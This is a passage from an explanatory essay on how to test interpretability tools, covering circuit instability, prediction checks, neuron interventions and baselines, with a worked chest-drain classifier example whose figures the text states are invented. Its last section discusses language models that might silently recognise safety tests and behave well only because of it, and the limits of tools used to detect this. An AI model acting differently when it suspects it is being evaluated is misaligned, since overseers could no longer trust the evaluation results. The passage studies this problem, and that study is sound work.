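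The problem is more serious for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts identified as producing a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The number of explanations was higher in larger networks, though lower in networks that had learned several functions at once.

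Language models are too large for this kind of exhaustive search, and the circuits found in them are also unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on resampled data and with different settings, and found that small changes produced very different circuits. They recommend reporting how much the circuits from repeated searches overlap. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that a better search method can reduce the variation due to resampling. But they also found that rewording a prompt tends to activate a different circuit, so some of the variation is in the model itself.

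Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a single valid explanation. They then have to judge each explanation by how well it predicts.

### Prediction: behaviour on new inputs

An explanation helps to find failure modes only if it has consequences for inputs that nobody has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the error of an explanation as its average error over a chosen set of questions about the network:

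error of explanation e = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer implied by e),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a classifier, the questions might be whether its answer would change after certain edits, and D would be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

The developer should write down the predictions before running the tests. The predictions should cover some changes that ought to have no effect, because an explanation that always predicts an effect will be right whenever there is one. Someone who has not seen the explanation should predict the same test results for comparison. The activation-reading tools tested with CHIVE failed this comparison, because predictions made from the conversation alone were just as good.

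A persuasive explanation can make predictions worse. In another part of that study, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour in words. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of prompt edits. But they misled strong models, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A label can predict when a feature will be active without predicting what the network will do. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, labels predicted feature activity well even for random networks, which cannot perform any useful task.

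### Intervention: changing the named feature

Changing a feature and observing the output gives stronger evidence than a map or a label. In an example from the interpretability company Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons made it answer "Simba" and cut the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

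*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that random neurons are not a sufficient control. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and new countries, so the selected neurons seemed to contain the model's knowledge of capitals.

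Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, not information about a particular country.

A more informative intervention copies activations from an input that differs in the feature of interest. Yavuz tried this with questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Across three small models, copying 12 neurons' activations from the question about the main character made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases. Copying random neurons' activations never did. But copying activations from an unrelated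 question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, changing four neurons was enough to change the answer in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so the 12 neurons were not a single mechanism. These results support the claim that changing these neurons is enough to change the answer, but not that the answer is stored only there.

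An intervention can also create an effect that doesn't occur in normal use, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and its output equals b. On normal X-rays, b is always 0, while a is 1 if there is a chest drain and −1 if there isn't, so drains don't affect the output. A researcher might mistakenly conclude that the direction (1, 1) represents drains. To test this, they could take an X-ray with a drain and replace the component of its activations along (1, 1) with that of an X-ray without one. This changes (a, b) from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so the output falls from 0 to −1 and the network wrongly appears to rely on drains.

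Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about this problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can mislead researchers about how a network works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found this way can still help predict and control a model. That defence is reasonable if the aim is control, but a developer looking for the cause of existing errors needs to know which pathway the network normally uses.

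Removing a component may leave a network's output unchanged because other parts compensate, so the lack of an effect does not prove that the network wasn't using the component.

### Baseline: reading the examples

Even when an explanation passes all these tests, the developer could sometimes have learned the same thing with a simpler method. Arun and colleagues compared saliency maps with a simple baseline, the average of all the outlines that experts had drawn around collapsed lungs in the training and validation data. This average is the same for every X-ray and contains no information about the classifier. It scored 0.142 at locating the collapse, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only one of the eight saliency methods did significantly better (0.224), and four did significantly worse. A network trained to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404.

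These scores matter more to doctors who use saliency maps to locate disease than to developers looking for spurious correlations, because a map that correctly showed a model's reliance on chest drains would highlight the drain and score badly. For those developers, the right baseline is an investigator with the same time and held-out examples but no tool.

### The five checks applied to chest drains

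Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its collapsed-lung classifier relies on chest drains. The numbers in this example are invented. A developer makes GradCAM maps for 100 correctly flagged X-rays that show a drain. The drain covers 2% of the average image but receives 30% of the highlighting.

For the control, the developer randomises the network's weights, and the drain's share of the highlighting falls to 3%. In a network trained on the same X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, the share is 8%. Some of the highlighting may therefore arise because tubes are conspicuous, but most of it seems specific to detecting collapsed lungs.

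Occlusion agrees with GradCAM, identifying the drain as the most important region in 74 of the 100 X-rays. The developer also retrains the classifier twice from different starting weights. The drain receives 27% of the highlighting in one new version and 9% in the other. The second version may really rely less on drains, so the claim could be true of the hospital's classifier but not of every classifier trained on this data.

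If the claim is right, the classifier should miss more collapsed lungs without a drain and raise more false alarms on X-rays with one. On new X-rays matched for the size of the collapse, it detects 180 of 200 cases with a drain and 120 of 200 without, a gap of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 38). It also flags 27 of 60 patients (45%) whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain, compared with 6% of healthy patients without one.

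The developer then erases the drain from the original 100 X-rays, and the classifier misses 38 of them. Erasing a heart-monitor wire of similar size causes only 4 misses. The drain was therefore necessary for roughly a third of the detections. The classifier still gets the other 62 right without the drain, so it detects more than just drains.

Finally, ten radiologists spend two hours looking for a pattern in the classifier's misses and a sample of its successes. Ten others do the same but also have the saliency maps. Seven in the first group and eight in the second identify the drain. The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 19, so there is no sign that the maps helped. The claim is well supported, but the hospital could probably have reached it without an interpretability tool.

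### Tools as a source of hypotheses

Some researchers consider these standards too strict, because a tool that only suggests hypotheses does not need to be reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts exploratory work from its recommendations. For example, heatmaps exposed the filled-in edges of aeroplane photographs, and changing the edges confirmed the flaw. That result did not depend on whether heatmaps in general can pass a randomisation test.

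Reliability still affects how long it takes to find a correct suggestion. If a share h of a tool's suggestions are correct and each takes c hours to test, finding a correct one takes c / h hours on average. With two-hour tests, this is 4 hours if half the suggestions are right and 40 hours if one in twenty is. A developer who uses the tool only for suggestions can skip the control and the agreement check, but still has to test each suggestion and compare the total effort with that of reading errors.

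Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers usually lack hypotheses. Extrapolating from their four cases, they expect that a leading language model could guess a roughly correct explanation for most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 tries. But this applies only to behaviour that someone has already noticed, and a tool might draw attention to a flaw that nobody has noticed, as with the aeroplanes.

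### Claims that no behavioural test can settle

Editing the input cannot clearly settle some claims. For example, a language model might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its response. A developer could make the prompt more realistic, but this would change other things too, and the model might still suspect a test. If its behaviour stayed the same, the developer would not know whether the model had never suspected a test or still suspected one.

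Developers have used interpretability tools on such questions in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety. Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Anthropic used the tools to investigate whether a model had silently recognised a test or reasoned about how it would be graded, and whether it had negative emotions that it did not express. Anthropic qualified most of the examples with warnings about how far to trust the tools. Karvonen and colleagues' negative results on prediction suggest that the warnings are justified. Three of these four researchers work at Anthropic, and the fourth was in its fellowship programme.

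If a feature labelled "this is a test" is active during a safety evaluation, the developer can measure how often it is active in ordinary conversations and check whether a second tool finds the same thing. The developer can also suppress the feature and see whether the model behaves worse. Yavuz's experiment shows why the developer should also suppress other equally active features for comparison, since suppressing any of them might damage the model. Even if only the labelled feature has an effect, it might represent something related, such as an artificial writing style.

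Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool would deserve more trust here if it improved predictions on questions with known answers. For now, evidence that a model recognised a test is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result. The tool may miss such evidence, so finding none is a much weaker reason to trust the result.
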